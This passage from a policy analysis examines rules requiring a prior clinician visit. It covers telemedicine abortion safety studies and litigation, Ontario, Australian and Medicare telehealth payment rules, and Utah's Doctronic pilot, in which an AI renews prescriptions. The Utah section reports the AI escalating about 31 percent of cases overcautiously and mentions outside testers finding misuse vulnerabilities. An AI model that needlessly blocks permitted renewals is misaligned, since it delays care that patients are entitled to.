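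A questionnaire had thus replaced the universal visit, and only uncertain cases were sent for one. In the cost model, this limits the cost of the scan to patients who need it. It also keeps the excluded share, q, close to zero, because a patient who gives a worrying answer gets a scan rather than a refusal. Utah's prescribing software likewise hands unclear cases to a clinician.

The questions work fairly well because patients usually know the answers. Most women can date a pregnancy with reasonable accuracy from their last period. Ectopic pregnancy is also rare among people seeking abortions, at about 0.2 percent, and Aiken and colleagues point out that scanning women without symptoms for such a rare condition produces many false alarms.

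Screening questions cannot detect an ectopic pregnancy in a woman with no symptoms or risk factors. For those patients, the remote service relied on a later check. It told them to call a 24-hour line if the bleeding was unusually light or heavy, and to take a pregnancy test three weeks after the misoprostol. To make treatment without a scan safe, a protocol from Australia's Royal Women's Hospital (2026) likewise relies on screening, risk assessment and "safety netting", meaning plans for noticing and handling a missed ectopic pregnancy. A later check can work because a missed case usually produces signs and a hospital can still treat it. It would help little if the harm were immediate or gave no warning.

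It also requires honest answers. Ryan Haight got his hydrocodone by lying on a questionnaire, and a patient past the 10-week limit has a reason to give a later date for her last period. A scan would show that she was past the limit, but a scan result is soon out of date, since a pregnancy of eight weeks reaches the limit two weeks later. An anchor for the length of a pregnancy therefore has a natural expiry date, unlike an examination under the Ryan Haight Act.

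### Complications treated elsewhere

The English figures come from the abortion providers' own records, which could miss a patient who went to her local hospital with heavy bleeding if the hospital never told the provider. Aiken and colleagues could not actively follow up patients, and they call this their main limitation. They checked with regulators, who knew of no serious incidents missing from the providers' databases, and argue that any under-reporting should affect both periods equally. That is plausible, but the pandemic changed where people went for care at the same time as the service went remote. If hospitals became harder to reach, more patients may have called their abortion provider about complications, which would make the remote service look worse than it was. Patients who had never visited the clinic may also have felt less connected to it and reported fewer complications,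 which would make the service look better than it was.

A smaller Scottish study, *Telemedicine medical abortion at home under 12 weeks’ gestation* (Reynolds-Wright, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021), followed 663 women in and around Edinburgh. It checked for missed complications by interviewing the women 4 and 14 days after treatment and searching regional hospital databases. About 98 percent had a complete abortion, and nobody needed a transfusion or a hospital stay for infection. This makes a large number of missed complications unlikely, but a complication that affects one patient in a thousand would have about an even chance of not appearing among 663 people.

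A randomised trial would have removed the differences between the periods. *Using telemedicine to improve early medical abortion at home (UTAH)* (Reynolds-Wright, Norrie and Cameron, 2023) describes one that researchers in Edinburgh began in January 2020. The trial randomly assigned patients to a telephone or an in-person consultation. The pandemic stopped it after about 125 people had joined, far too few to measure rare complications.

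The main American study followed patients more closely than the English one. *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA* (Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,034 abortions from three online clinics between April 2021 and January 2022. The clinics screened patients on their medical history and sent those with risk factors or uncertain pregnancy dates for a scan. Some of those sent for a scan then chose to visit a clinic instead and left the study. Only 8 percent of the patients who remained in the study had a scan before treatment. Nearly three-quarters of patients communicated with their clinic by secure text message, without a scheduled call, and their results were about as good as those of patients who had a video appointment.

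Of the abortions, 97.7 percent were complete without further treatment, and 0.25 percent led to a serious complication, meaning a transfusion, abdominal surgery, a night in hospital or death. Nobody died. Six patients had an ectopic pregnancy, and one of these ruptured. The study had no comparison group, so Upadhyay and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of in-person care, which found serious complications in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of cases.

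The researchers knew the outcome for only 74 percent of patients and estimated the rest statistically. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that the missing patients had ten times the odds of a serious complication. This raised the overall rate to 1.1 percent, which is several times the main estimate but still low. They also found no pregnancies past 10 weeks, which they doubted because an earlier study had found a rate of 0.38 percent. They suggest that patients who had given a wrong date may have kept quiet for fear of being held responsible.

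The American results also indicate that the English study missed some complications. About 0.10 percent of the American patients had a transfusion, compared with 0.02 percent in England after the change. These rates are based on six and seven cases, so chance could account for part of the gap. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the higher British success rate may be due to the lack of routine follow-up. Under-reporting makes the English rates too low, but it affects the before-and-after comparison only if the amount of under-reporting changed in the spring of 2020.

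### The claim that one patient in ten is seriously harmed

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a far higher complication rate. In *The Abortion Pill Harms Women* (2025), Jamie Bryan Hall and Ryan Anderson examined insurance claims covering 865,727 abortions between 2017 and 2023. They reported that 10.93 percent of patients had a serious adverse event within 45 days, more than 40 times the rate in Upadhyay's study. Louisiana attached the report to a lawsuit seeking to restore the in-person rule.

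Critics objected mainly to what Hall and Anderson counted as serious. The pair's total includes emergency department visits, procedures to finish an incomplete abortion, and ectopic pregnancies, which the pills don't cause. Critics also complained that the think tank had not named its database or submitted the work for peer review. Hall and Anderson stood by the figure, arguing that insurance claims reflect ordinary patients, while the low rate on the drug's label comes from trials on healthy women under close medical care.

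The rate of serious events depends on how they are defined. In Upadhyay's study, 1.3 percent of patients went to an emergency department, and 38 percent of those visits led to no treatment. Another 1.4 percent had a procedure to complete the abortion. Adding both groups and the ectopic pregnancies would raise the rate of serious events from 0.25 percent to about 3 percent at most. *Sexual and reproductive health service delivery innovations and adaptations during COVID-19*, a systematic review that counted additional procedures as adverse events, reported an average rate of 4.9 percent for remote abortion care, with an interval from 0 to 18.6 percent.

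Even 3 percent is well below 10.93 percent. Some of the remaining gap may be complications that patients never reported to their online clinic, since claims data include treatment at other hospitals. Some may come from billing codes that make expected bleeding or a precautionary check look like a complication.

But even if the 10.93 percent figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about whether an in-person visit makes the drug safer. It combines the later years with roughly the first half of the period, when American patients normally had to collect mifepristone in person. A high rate under both rules would be evidence about the drug's risks, not the effect of the visit. To support requiring a visit, the claims data would have to show that complications became more common without one among otherwise similar patients.

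### What the studies can't show about coercion

Rosalie Markezich, who is suing alongside Louisiana, says her boyfriend obtained mifepristone by mail and that she took it "under immense pressure and fearing for her safety", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. Her lawyers say in Alliance Defending Freedom's *5th Circuit temporarily halts Biden-era abortion-by-mail scheme* (2026) that the pills came from a doctor in California.

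If a woman in this position has no medical complications, her abortion would count as a success in every study described above. Aiken and colleagues report that none of 1,243 patients in one provider's survey said they had been unable to talk in private. But the survey was voluntary, and a woman whose partner watches her phone is unlikely to tell a stranger about it.

A required visit would have made it harder for a boyfriend to get the pills without his girlfriend, and a nurse could have spoken to her alone, though she might still have been too frightened to say anything. A visit can also keep a woman with a controlling partner from getting care. Aiken and colleagues cite a fall in British requests for pills from outside the health service after the change, and infer that telemedicine reached women who had been too vulnerable to attend a clinic. Nobody has measured how these effects compare.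 A private video call would be less demanding than a visit and would at least confirm that a woman was making the request, which a text exchange cannot do.

### The American rule in court

The US rule was less specific than British practice. *Safety and Efficacy of Telehealth Medication Abortions in the US* (Upadhyay, Koenig and Meckstroth, 2021) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, required patients to receive mifepristone in a medical office, clinic or hospital. The rule did not require a scan.

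A federal judge suspended the rule in July 2020 because of the pandemic, and the Supreme Court restored it in January 2021. That April, the FDA said it would stop enforcing the rule during the emergency. It formally removed the rule in 2023, which allowed prescribers to send the drug by mail. Anti-abortion doctors had already challenged the FDA's decisions on the drug, but in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that they could not sue because they had not suffered the kind of injury that gives someone standing.

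Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, sued in October 2025. On May 1, 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated the in-person rule while the case continued. The panel accepted that Louisiana had been injured, because mailed pills undermined its ban and led to Medicaid spending on emergency care. It also criticised the FDA's evidence, saying the agency had relaxed the rule and then relied on the resulting absence of data. Any regulator that drops a check faces this difficulty, because a lack of bad reports may only mean that nobody was looking for problems.

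The Supreme Court blocked the order on May 14, and its stay lasts until it resolves any further appeal. So a new Fifth Circuit ruling would not change the rules immediately, according to the Associated Press' *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned* (2026). Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports that a different panel asked Louisiana tough questions about its standing at a September hearing. Federal judges in Hawaii and Virginia have found the FDA's remaining restrictions too tight.

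In December 2026, federal rules still let clinicians prescribe mifepristone remotely and mail it. State law is often stricter. Thirteen states ban abortion at every stage, and in 2024 Upadhyay and colleagues counted 11 others that allowed abortion but prohibited remote treatment without tests. Many Democratic-led states protect clinicians who send pills to patients elsewhere. A patient in a state with a ban may be able to get the pills this way, but if her answers suggest that she needs a scan, she may not have easy access to a clinic, the fallback that the British questionnaire relied on.

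The FDA could also restore the in-person visit requirement without waiting for the courts. It began reviewing mifepristone in September 2025 and expects to finish the safety evaluation by March 2027, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*.

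## Places that kept or restored a prior-visit rule: Ontario, Australia and Medicare

An abortion patient has usually never met the clinician before, so a required visit provides an examination and little more. In family medicine, an earlier visit often means the doctor also knows the patient, keeps the records and can see the patient again. Some of these benefits don't depend on the doctor and patient having met in person. Ontario, Australia and the US Medicare programme have all tied payment for some remote care to an earlier visit or relationship. Their experience gives some idea of whether the physical visit matters or whether it is enough that the clinician knows the patient.

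### Known doctors and strangers in Ontario

The most useful comparison comes from a year when Ontario paid doctors the same for a remote appointment whether or not they knew the patient. *Virtual Visits With Own Family Physician vs Outside Family Physician* (Lapointe-Shaw, Salahub and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.2 million people who were enrolled with a family doctor and had a telephone or video appointment with a family doctor between April 2021 and March 2022. One in five had the appointment with a doctor outside their own doctor's group. The researchers counted how many of these patients, and how many of the rest, went to an emergency department in the next seven days.

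The patients who saw outside doctors were younger and had seen their own doctor about half as often over the previous two years. To make the groups comparable, Lapointe-Shaw and colleagues used propensity score matching. They estimated each patient's chance of seeing an outside doctor from recorded characteristics, including age, income, general health, earlier visits, diagnosis and whether the appointment fell on a weekend. They then paired each patient who had seen an outside doctor with one who had seen their own doctor but had almost the same estimated chance and came from the same broad age group and type of area. This produced 942,983 pairs.

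In the matched groups, 3.3 percent of the outside doctors' patients went to an emergency department within a week, compared with 2.0 percent of those who had talked to their own doctor. That is a 66 percent higher risk, or one extra emergency visit for every 77 outside appointments. The gap was widest on the first day, when the risk was about double. Visits for minor problems were 90 percent more common, and visits for serious ones were 46 percent more common. Not all of these visits are signs of harm, since a doctor who hears about chest pain over the telephone should send the patient to hospital.

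To check for hidden differences between the groups, the researchers counted emergency visits for serious car accidents 3 to 30 days after the appointment, since the choice of doctor should hardly affect these. The outside doctors' patients had 129 such visits and the others had 97, so the groups still differed in some way. Lapointe-Shaw and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference would have to be much stronger than this to explain the whole result. But car accidents are not a good measure of how impatient patients were to get care. Someone with a frightening symptom may call whichever doctor answers first and then go to the hospital anyway. The matching accounted for the diagnosis but not for how urgent it felt to the patient, so the 66 percent figure may well be too high.

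The study also can't show that the benefit came from an earlier physical visit. "Own doctor" meant the doctor the patient was enrolled with, and at least a quarter of the patients in that group had not seen this doctor at all in the previous two years.

The doctor's ability to examine the patient afterwards may matter more. The researchers also looked at 30,216 patients of companies that typically offer remote appointments and no physical examination. Of these, 6.2 percent went to an emergency department within a week, three times the rate among matched patients who had talked to their own doctor. Lapointe-Shaw and colleagues suggest that some patients go there because they see no other way to get a prompt examination. Their earlier study, *Characteristics and Health Care Use of Patients Attending Virtual Walk-in Clinics*, found that only 0.2 percent of these clinics' patients saw the same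 doctor in person within 30 days, compared with 11 percent of other Ontarians who had a remote appointment with a family doctor.

Remote care by itself seems to do little harm. *Virtual Care and Emergency Department Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers 13,820 Ontario family doctors and their 13 million patients. Patients whose doctors worked mostly by telephone and video had no more emergency visits than patients whose doctors did so least. If physical contact kept people out of hospital, the first group would probably have had more visits.

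### Ontario's lower fee for strangers

On December 1, 2022, Ontario began paying doctors much less for remote appointments with patients they didn't know. According to the Ontario Ministry of Health's *Virtual Care 1* (2022), the simplest way for a doctor to qualify for the full fee is to have seen the patient in person in the previous 24 months. A family doctor also qualifies, with no time limit, if the patient has enrolled with that doctor or the same group. Since nearly 80 percent of Ontarians have enrolled with a family doctor, most people can keep getting remote care from their own practice without an in-person visit.

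Specialists can qualify without seeing the patient in person. In one of the ministry's examples, a dermatologist first sees a man with a skin eruption by video, which starts the relationship. After 24 months of video appointments, the family doctor can refer him again, and a new video consultation renews the relationship for another 24 months. Ontario had planned to require an in-person visit every two years. According to The Canadian Press' *Ontario and its doctors reach virtual-care billing deal* (2022), the province relented after the Ontario Medical Association objected that the rule would disproportionately affect Indigenous people on First Nations, rural patients and people with disabilities.

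Doctors who don't qualify can still treat the patient, but they get only $20 for a video appointment and $15 for a telephone call, according to the Ontario Medical Association's *Ontario makes virtual care permanent*. The ministry gives the example of a man on holiday who finds a tick on his leg and calls a virtual clinic he saw advertised on the subway. The doctor who advises him gets $15. In terms of the five settings, Ontario pays less for a case without an anchor instead of refusing it. A low enough fee can have the same effect as a refusal if clinics stop offering the service.

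Remote care declined slightly when Ontario's new fees began. *Impact of billing policy changes on telehealth use in Ontario* reports that telehealth visits fell by 6.7 percent and the number of doctors using telehealth by 10 percent. The total number of outpatient visits didn't fall, which suggests that patients went to clinics instead. The effect varied with age, illness and how rural the area was, but apparently not with income.

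The relationship rule may not have caused all of this, because on the same day Ontario also cut the fee for most telephone appointments with known patients to 85 percent of the in-person fee. *The Impact of Ontario’s Virtual Care Payment Model on Cancer Care* (Suleman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that after the changes, telephone appointments at a large Toronto cancer centre fell from 13 to 7 percent of all visits, while video rose from 4 to 12 percent. Cancer specialists can establish a relationship by video, so the telephone fees probably explain most of that shift.

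Neither study measured patients' health. The emergency-visit comparison can't show whether the new fees affected it, because the data end eight months before the fees began. No study appears to have tested whether emergency visits fell afterwards.

The comparison also leaves out people without a family doctor, who have the most to lose. CTV News' *New virtual care fees come into effect today in Ontario* quotes William Cherniak, who founded a company that connects doctors with patients online, as saying that 1.8 million Ontarians have no family doctor. More than 12,000 people signed a petition against the change. Cherniak's company stood to lose income, but the objection is serious. Suppose the lower fee stops 77 people from using an outside doctor. If they all reach their own doctor instead, and the whole difference in the study is causal, this prevents one emergency visit. If 10 percent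 of those who reach no doctor go to an emergency department (an invented figure), the benefit disappears once about one person in six reaches no doctor.

### Australia's 12-month rule

Australia's public insurance scheme, also called Medicare, began to pay for telephone and video appointments much more widely in 2020. According to Knapp (2021), in *MBS telehealth items and the 12-month rule*, GPs have been able to offer subsidised telehealth since July 20 of that year only to patients they already have a relationship with. The patient must have had a face-to-face appointment with the same doctor or practice in the previous 12 months. Knapp adds that the rule came back into effect in October 2021.

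The visit links the patient to the practice more than to a person. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *MBS telehealth eligible telehealth practitioner requirement* (2025), an appointment with another doctor at the practice counts, and one with a practice nurse acting on a doctor's behalf can count too. A patient who saw the nurse in January can therefore have a subsidised call in November with a GP who has never met them. Earlier video and telephone appointments don't count, so a GP who has talked to a patient by video every month for two years normally has to see them in person before the next subsidised call.

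The exemptions are broad. Babies under 12 months, homeless people and residents of declared disaster areas don't need the visit. Neither do patients of Aboriginal medical services, or people who want help with sexual and reproductive health, blood-borne viruses, eating disorders or urgent problems late at night. A chronic illness or weak immune system doesn't by itself qualify a patient for an exemption. The rule doesn't apply to specialists other than GPs, so a patient can have a first appointment with one by video.

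In 2022 the health minister asked the independent MBS Review Advisory Committee to review the arrangements. Its *Telehealth Post-Implementation Review* (2024) gives the rule's purpose as continuity of care, which is associated with the best clinical outcomes. The committee concluded that remote appointments can work as well as in-person ones when the doctor already knows the patient and the illness has been diagnosed. This supports remote care from a doctor who knows the patient, but it doesn't show that care from one who doesn't is worse, or that a doctor stops knowing a patient after 12 months. The committee acknowledged that many of the studies were small, biased or foreign, and that gaps in the evidence made strong recommendations difficult.

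The committee worried most about online businesses that sell prescriptions, medical certificates and referrals after a quick consultation whose result the patient has chosen in advance. It had some evidence from an exemption that let patients get help quitting smoking without a prior visit. Some providers appeared to offer only this service, and patients typically had one consultation. Pharmacies dispensed no more subsidised stop-smoking medicines than before, though shortages might have affected those figures. The government ended the exemption in January 2024. In this case, dropping the visit seems to have created a business without getting more people treated, but the committee had no measure of harm to patients.

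The rule originally did not cover nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training and prescribing rights. The Medical Republic's *Moves to close nurse practitioner telehealth loophole* describes clinics that used them to offer telehealth that was free to patients and required no prior visit. The 12-month rule has applied to most of their telehealth services since November 1, 2025. On the same day, the government removed the exemption for GPs' mental health treatment plans, although GPs can still provide psychological therapy remotely without a prior visit. The committee had recommended linking the plans to a registered practice. It had also warned that ending mental health exemptions could cut off rural patients, people living with domestic violence and students who had moved away from home.

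The November 2025 changes also loosened the rule for many patients. Anyone registered with a practice through MyMedicare, a voluntary scheme, can now get subsidised telehealth there without a visit in the past 12 months. Registering has its own face-to-face requirements, according to the committee.

No study seems to have measured whether Australia's rule made patients safer or kept them from care. The closest evidence concerns a different restriction, the removal of telephone appointments for planning chronic illness care. *Temporal changes in chronic disease management in primary care* estimates that 39,327 fewer people used these services in July 2021 than expected without the pandemic and telehealth. Patients who find video difficult can evidently drop out of care when they lose the telephone option, and a compulsory visit might have a similar effect on people who find travel difficult.

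### Medicare's repeatedly postponed visit

In 2020 the US Congress permanently allowed Medicare patients to get mental health care at home by telehealth, provided the clinician has seen the patient in person within the six months before the first remote session. After that, the patient needs an in-person visit at least every 12 months, unless the patient and clinician agree that the visit would be an undue burden and the clinician records this (Center for Connected Health Policy, 2025). Rural patients are exempt.

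Mehrotra, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Person Visits Before Initiation of Telemedicine for Mental Illness*, checked how many patients would have met the condition if it had been in force. They used records for everyone in traditional Medicare and looked at each patient's first remote session with a given clinician. In 2022, only 18.4 percent of these sessions followed an in-person visit with the same clinician in the previous six months. The share was 24 percent for patients within a mile of the clinician and 11 percent for those at least 60 miles away. It was about 16 percent for Black and Hispanic patients and 19 percent for white patients.

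The share of patients who would have lost care is probably lower than four in five, because many could have made the trip if they had to. But some clinicians no longer had anywhere to see patients in person. *Characteristics of Mental Health Specialists Who Shifted Their Practice Entirely to Telemedicine* reports that 13 percent of the US mental health specialists it covers had stopped in-person visits by 2022.

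Congress kept postponing the condition, along with the end of Medicare's other pandemic telehealth rules, to the start of 2025, then to April and then to October. It had passed no further extension when the government shut down on October 1, 2025, so the condition took effect for new mental health patients. For most other kinds of care, the much stricter limits from before the pandemic returned.

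The effect was quick. Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, compared the first 17 days of October with the previous three months, using records from a large network of health systems. Telehealth's share of office visits fell by 24 percent among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13 percent among those in Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version. In several states, including Florida and New York, the fall was close to or above 40 percent.

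The researchers attribute the fall to uncertainty over payment. Clinicians could continue, but Medicare didn't promise to pay them later, according to PBS News' *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth*. Some continued and risked not being paid, while others stopped. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown* cites a trade group's estimate that about 30 percent of hospitals and health systems halted telehealth for Medicare patients.

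This was a natural experiment in withdrawing telehealth, but a poor test of the in-person condition. The 24 percent figure covers all kinds of care, and most of the lost coverage was unrelated to the requirement for a prior mental health visit. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also considered patients who had already begun remote mental health care to be established, so they needed only the yearly visit. A fall in telehealth's share of visits doesn't show whether patients went to a clinic instead or got no care, and no study seems to have tracked their health afterward.

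Congress restored the pandemic rules in November, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Medicare Telehealth Updates* says CMS would allow clinicians to submit claims retroactively for care provided during the gap. After another brief lapse, a law signed on February 3, 2026 delayed the in-person visit requirement for most remote mental health care until January 1, 2028, according to Medical Economics (2026). As of December 2026, Medicare patients can therefore still start such care without an in-person visit.

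### Who lost access, and whether anyone was safer

The Ryan Haight Act accepts a single undated visit, whereas these payment rules all put a time limit on it:

| | Ontario | Australia | US Medicare, mental health (postponed to 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know the patient | The doctor, or the group where the patient has enrolled | The clinician or the practice | Generally the treating clinician |
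| Anchor lifetime | 24 months; no expiry for enrolled patients | 12 months; no yearly visit for registered patients | 6 months before the first session, then 12 months |
| Can remote contact replace the visit? | Yes, a video consultation with a specialist | No | No, except for patients already in remote care |
| Main exemptions | Some early pregnancy, addiction and palliative care | Babies, homeless people, disaster areas, Aboriginal medical services, sexual health, eating disorders | Rural patients; later visits that would be an undue burden |
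| If the condition is not met | A fee of $15 or $20 | No subsidy | No payment |

Which clinicians' visits count may affect access more than how long a visit remains valid. In the Medicare data for 2019 to 2022, extending the period from 6 to 12 months would have raised the share of patients who qualified from 34.5 to 39.4 percent. In the 2022 data, accepting a visit to anyone in the same practice, as Australia does, would have raised the share from 18.4 to 28.2 percent. However, a colleague who saw the patient may know little about the patient's mental health.

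Payment rules are also harder on poorer patients. Patients with no regular doctor lose the subsidy, but those with money can pay for the appointment themselves. The rule leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the businesses that worried the Australian committee can continue to charge patients directly. The committee pointed out that these private consultations may still lead to subsidised prescriptions, tests and referrals.

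Nobody has shown that any of the three rules made patients safer. The Ontario comparison is the best reason to think one might, but it supports having a doctor who is responsible for the patient and can examine them later, whether or not the two have met recently. Enrolment in Ontario and registration in Australia come closer to that arrangement than a requirement for a recent visit does. Australia's 2025 change could allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare registered patients who have not visited their practice in the past year with similar patients who have, and see whether the first group has more emergency visits after a remote appointment.

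## Utah's pilots: AI that renews prescriptions a clinician first wrote

In Ontario, Australia and US Medicare, a clinician still makes every decision, and the payment rules concern only how well that clinician knows the patient. In Utah's pilots, a clinician writes the first prescription and software decides on later renewals. This is probably the closest that medicine has come to an anchor rule for AI agents. In October 2026 the state went further and approved an AI that writes first prescriptions, with no earlier decision by a clinician to serve as the anchor.

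### What the Doctronic agreement allows

Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes an attached list of 192 entries, ranging from vitamin D and melatonin to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. The agreement excludes controlled substances. The office later said the list also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

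That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes the diabetes drug metformin. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy names metformin as a drug for which a recent kidney test is relevant.

The agreement sets no maximum age for the original prescription. It also sets no fixed number of refills a patient may have before seeing a clinician again, leaving that to the accepted standard of care for each drug. If a patient photographs a two-year-old bottle and the pharmacy network shows nothing newer, no written time limit appears to stop the renewal. The software would have to catch any problem through its questions about the illness and its treatment.

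Several people can still stop a renewal. The software must escalate a case if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician before handing over the drug.

Physicians must check every renewal in a group of medicines beforehand until Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approves moving it to the next stage. Published accounts of this requirement differ because the office changed the terms after signing the agreement, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Originally, Doctronic was going to move to the next stage after filling 250 prescriptions in total. The signed agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes,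 while Dinsmore reports that the requirement covers the first 250 renewals in each class.

The new rule is much stricter. If its groups are the nine drug classes on the list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. The rule also stops good results on common drugs from counting in favour of rarer ones. For example, only five of the 192 entries are in the class of drugs that prevent clots, so if patients had requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 requests would have involved one of them.

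Accounts of the second phase differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in that phase. Under the signed agreement, physicians still review every second-phase decision, but only afterwards, and sampling starts in the third phase.

### The first five months of data

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when a physician was still checking every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest, for example when the patient needed new laboratory work. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

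A second physician then looked at the disagreements and usually considered the extra information unnecessary. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate. Physicians judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests per 1,000 |
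|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither was ready to renew | 22 |
| Escalated | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disagreements were rechecked. A second physician might have objected to some of the 655 approvals if those had been rechecked too.

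The AI was too cautious about four times as often as it recommended a renewal that neither physician would approve. Excess caution does less harm here than under an in-person rule, because an escalated patient reaches a physician instead of being turned away. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to make the AI less cautious. Doctronic may want to move faster. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

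The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 cases, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and 91 percent agreement on those 180 is consistent with a long-run agreement rate of about 86 to 95 percent.

The safety record has the same weakness. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But even if 180 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 60. And since a physician approved each renewal before release, a clean record is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

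Doctronic also used a published scale to rate the risk in each case where its AI and a physician disagreed, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevent anyone from getting controlled drugs.

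### Agreement with physicians is not an outcome

The 91 percent figure measures concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewer agrees with the AI. It doesn't measure outcomes, such as whether patients' blood pressure stayed under control, whether they kept taking their medicine, or how many had a serious bleed. The state planned to collect most outcome measures in later phases, and it acknowledges on its status page that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. It has only anecdotes, for example about service in several languages and at any hour.

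The bigger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a specialist stopped the man's lisinopril last month, but the AI gets no record of this from the man or the pharmacy network. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the mistake goes into the data as an agreement. High concordance is evidence that the AI draws conclusions much as a physician would from the same file, but it is hardly any evidence that the file is complete, which is what a prior examination or a full health record is supposed to ensure.

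*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, 91 percent may be close to the best score any system could get, since some of the disagreement comes from differences among physicians. But two physicians who read the same incomplete file can make the same mistake, and reviewers may go along with a recommendation because it is already on the screen (automation bias).

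The state has started an independent evaluation, and its slides list outside validation of the company's figures as one of the changes to the pilot. No results appear to be public yet. The pilot was still in its first phase when the American College of Physicians wrote about it in late June 2026, and the state doesn't appear to have announced a move to the second phase. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October. According to the FAQ, the pilot continues only if the office extends it.

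When the state announced the pilot in January, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's much-quoted claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments. The company's founders are among the study's authors. Urgent-care patients have a new complaint and a clinician on the screen, so the figure doesn't cover refill patients, whose old diagnoses may be out of date.

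### Whether a renewal should need a doctor's records

Critics of the pilot had pointed out that Doctronic worked without patients' health records. On May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded with a memorandum that compares three options:

- **Option A** would have made the record compulsory. Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record.
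- **Option B** keeps both steps but makes them voluntary. Doctronic must recommend them by the patient's second visit and record the reason if the patient declines.
- **Option C** would have left the pilot unchanged.

The office chose Option B mainly to protect access. It cited the estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults lack a primary care provider, along with national estimates of 9.7 and 25 percent.

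These figures probably overstate how many people Option A would have shut out, because a patient with no doctor could still have taken the free video appointment, and some people without a doctor have no prescription to renew. Some people with a doctor would also have needed the appointment, because their doctor's records aren't on a network that Doctronic can reach. Option A resembles the version of the cost model in which people without an anchor see a remote clinician. In that version, even a weak check produced a small gain. Option A would have excluded only people who couldn't or wouldn't take a video call, and nobody knows how many there are. Doctronic would have paid for the clinicians' time.

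The office also argued that compulsory records would add little safety. It said the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, but the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests and visits for several drugs on the list. It also said a physician was checking every renewal, which is true only of the first phase. Its comparison with ordinary care is more convincing, since many conventional renewals are also approved without anyone opening the full record. Option B has another advantage for a pilot, because the reasons patients give for declining will show whether they lack a doctor, worry about privacy or see no need.

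The office's main evidence that refusing people does harm is non-adherence, when patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. The memorandum cites an estimate that links non-adherence to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30 percent of non-adherence, but he included patients who can't afford their medicine. A quick $4 renewal doesn't help someone who can't pay for the drug, so the number of deaths it could prevent is unknown and may be far smaller than 125,000.

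For riskier drugs, the office proposed definite limits:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for an irregular heartbeat | Removal from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding before every refill; a first fill of 30 days; a physician visit at about day 90, then twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
| Prednisone, long-term | A physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
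| Prednisone and similar steroids, short courses | No renewal by the AI alone |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |

These limits give the anchor an expiry date, which the original agreement lacked. They are also consistent with the renewal-interval formula, which requires more frequent checks for more dangerous drugs. But coverage is uneven, because the memorandum sets no schedule for ticagrelor, which is on Doctronic's list and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel.

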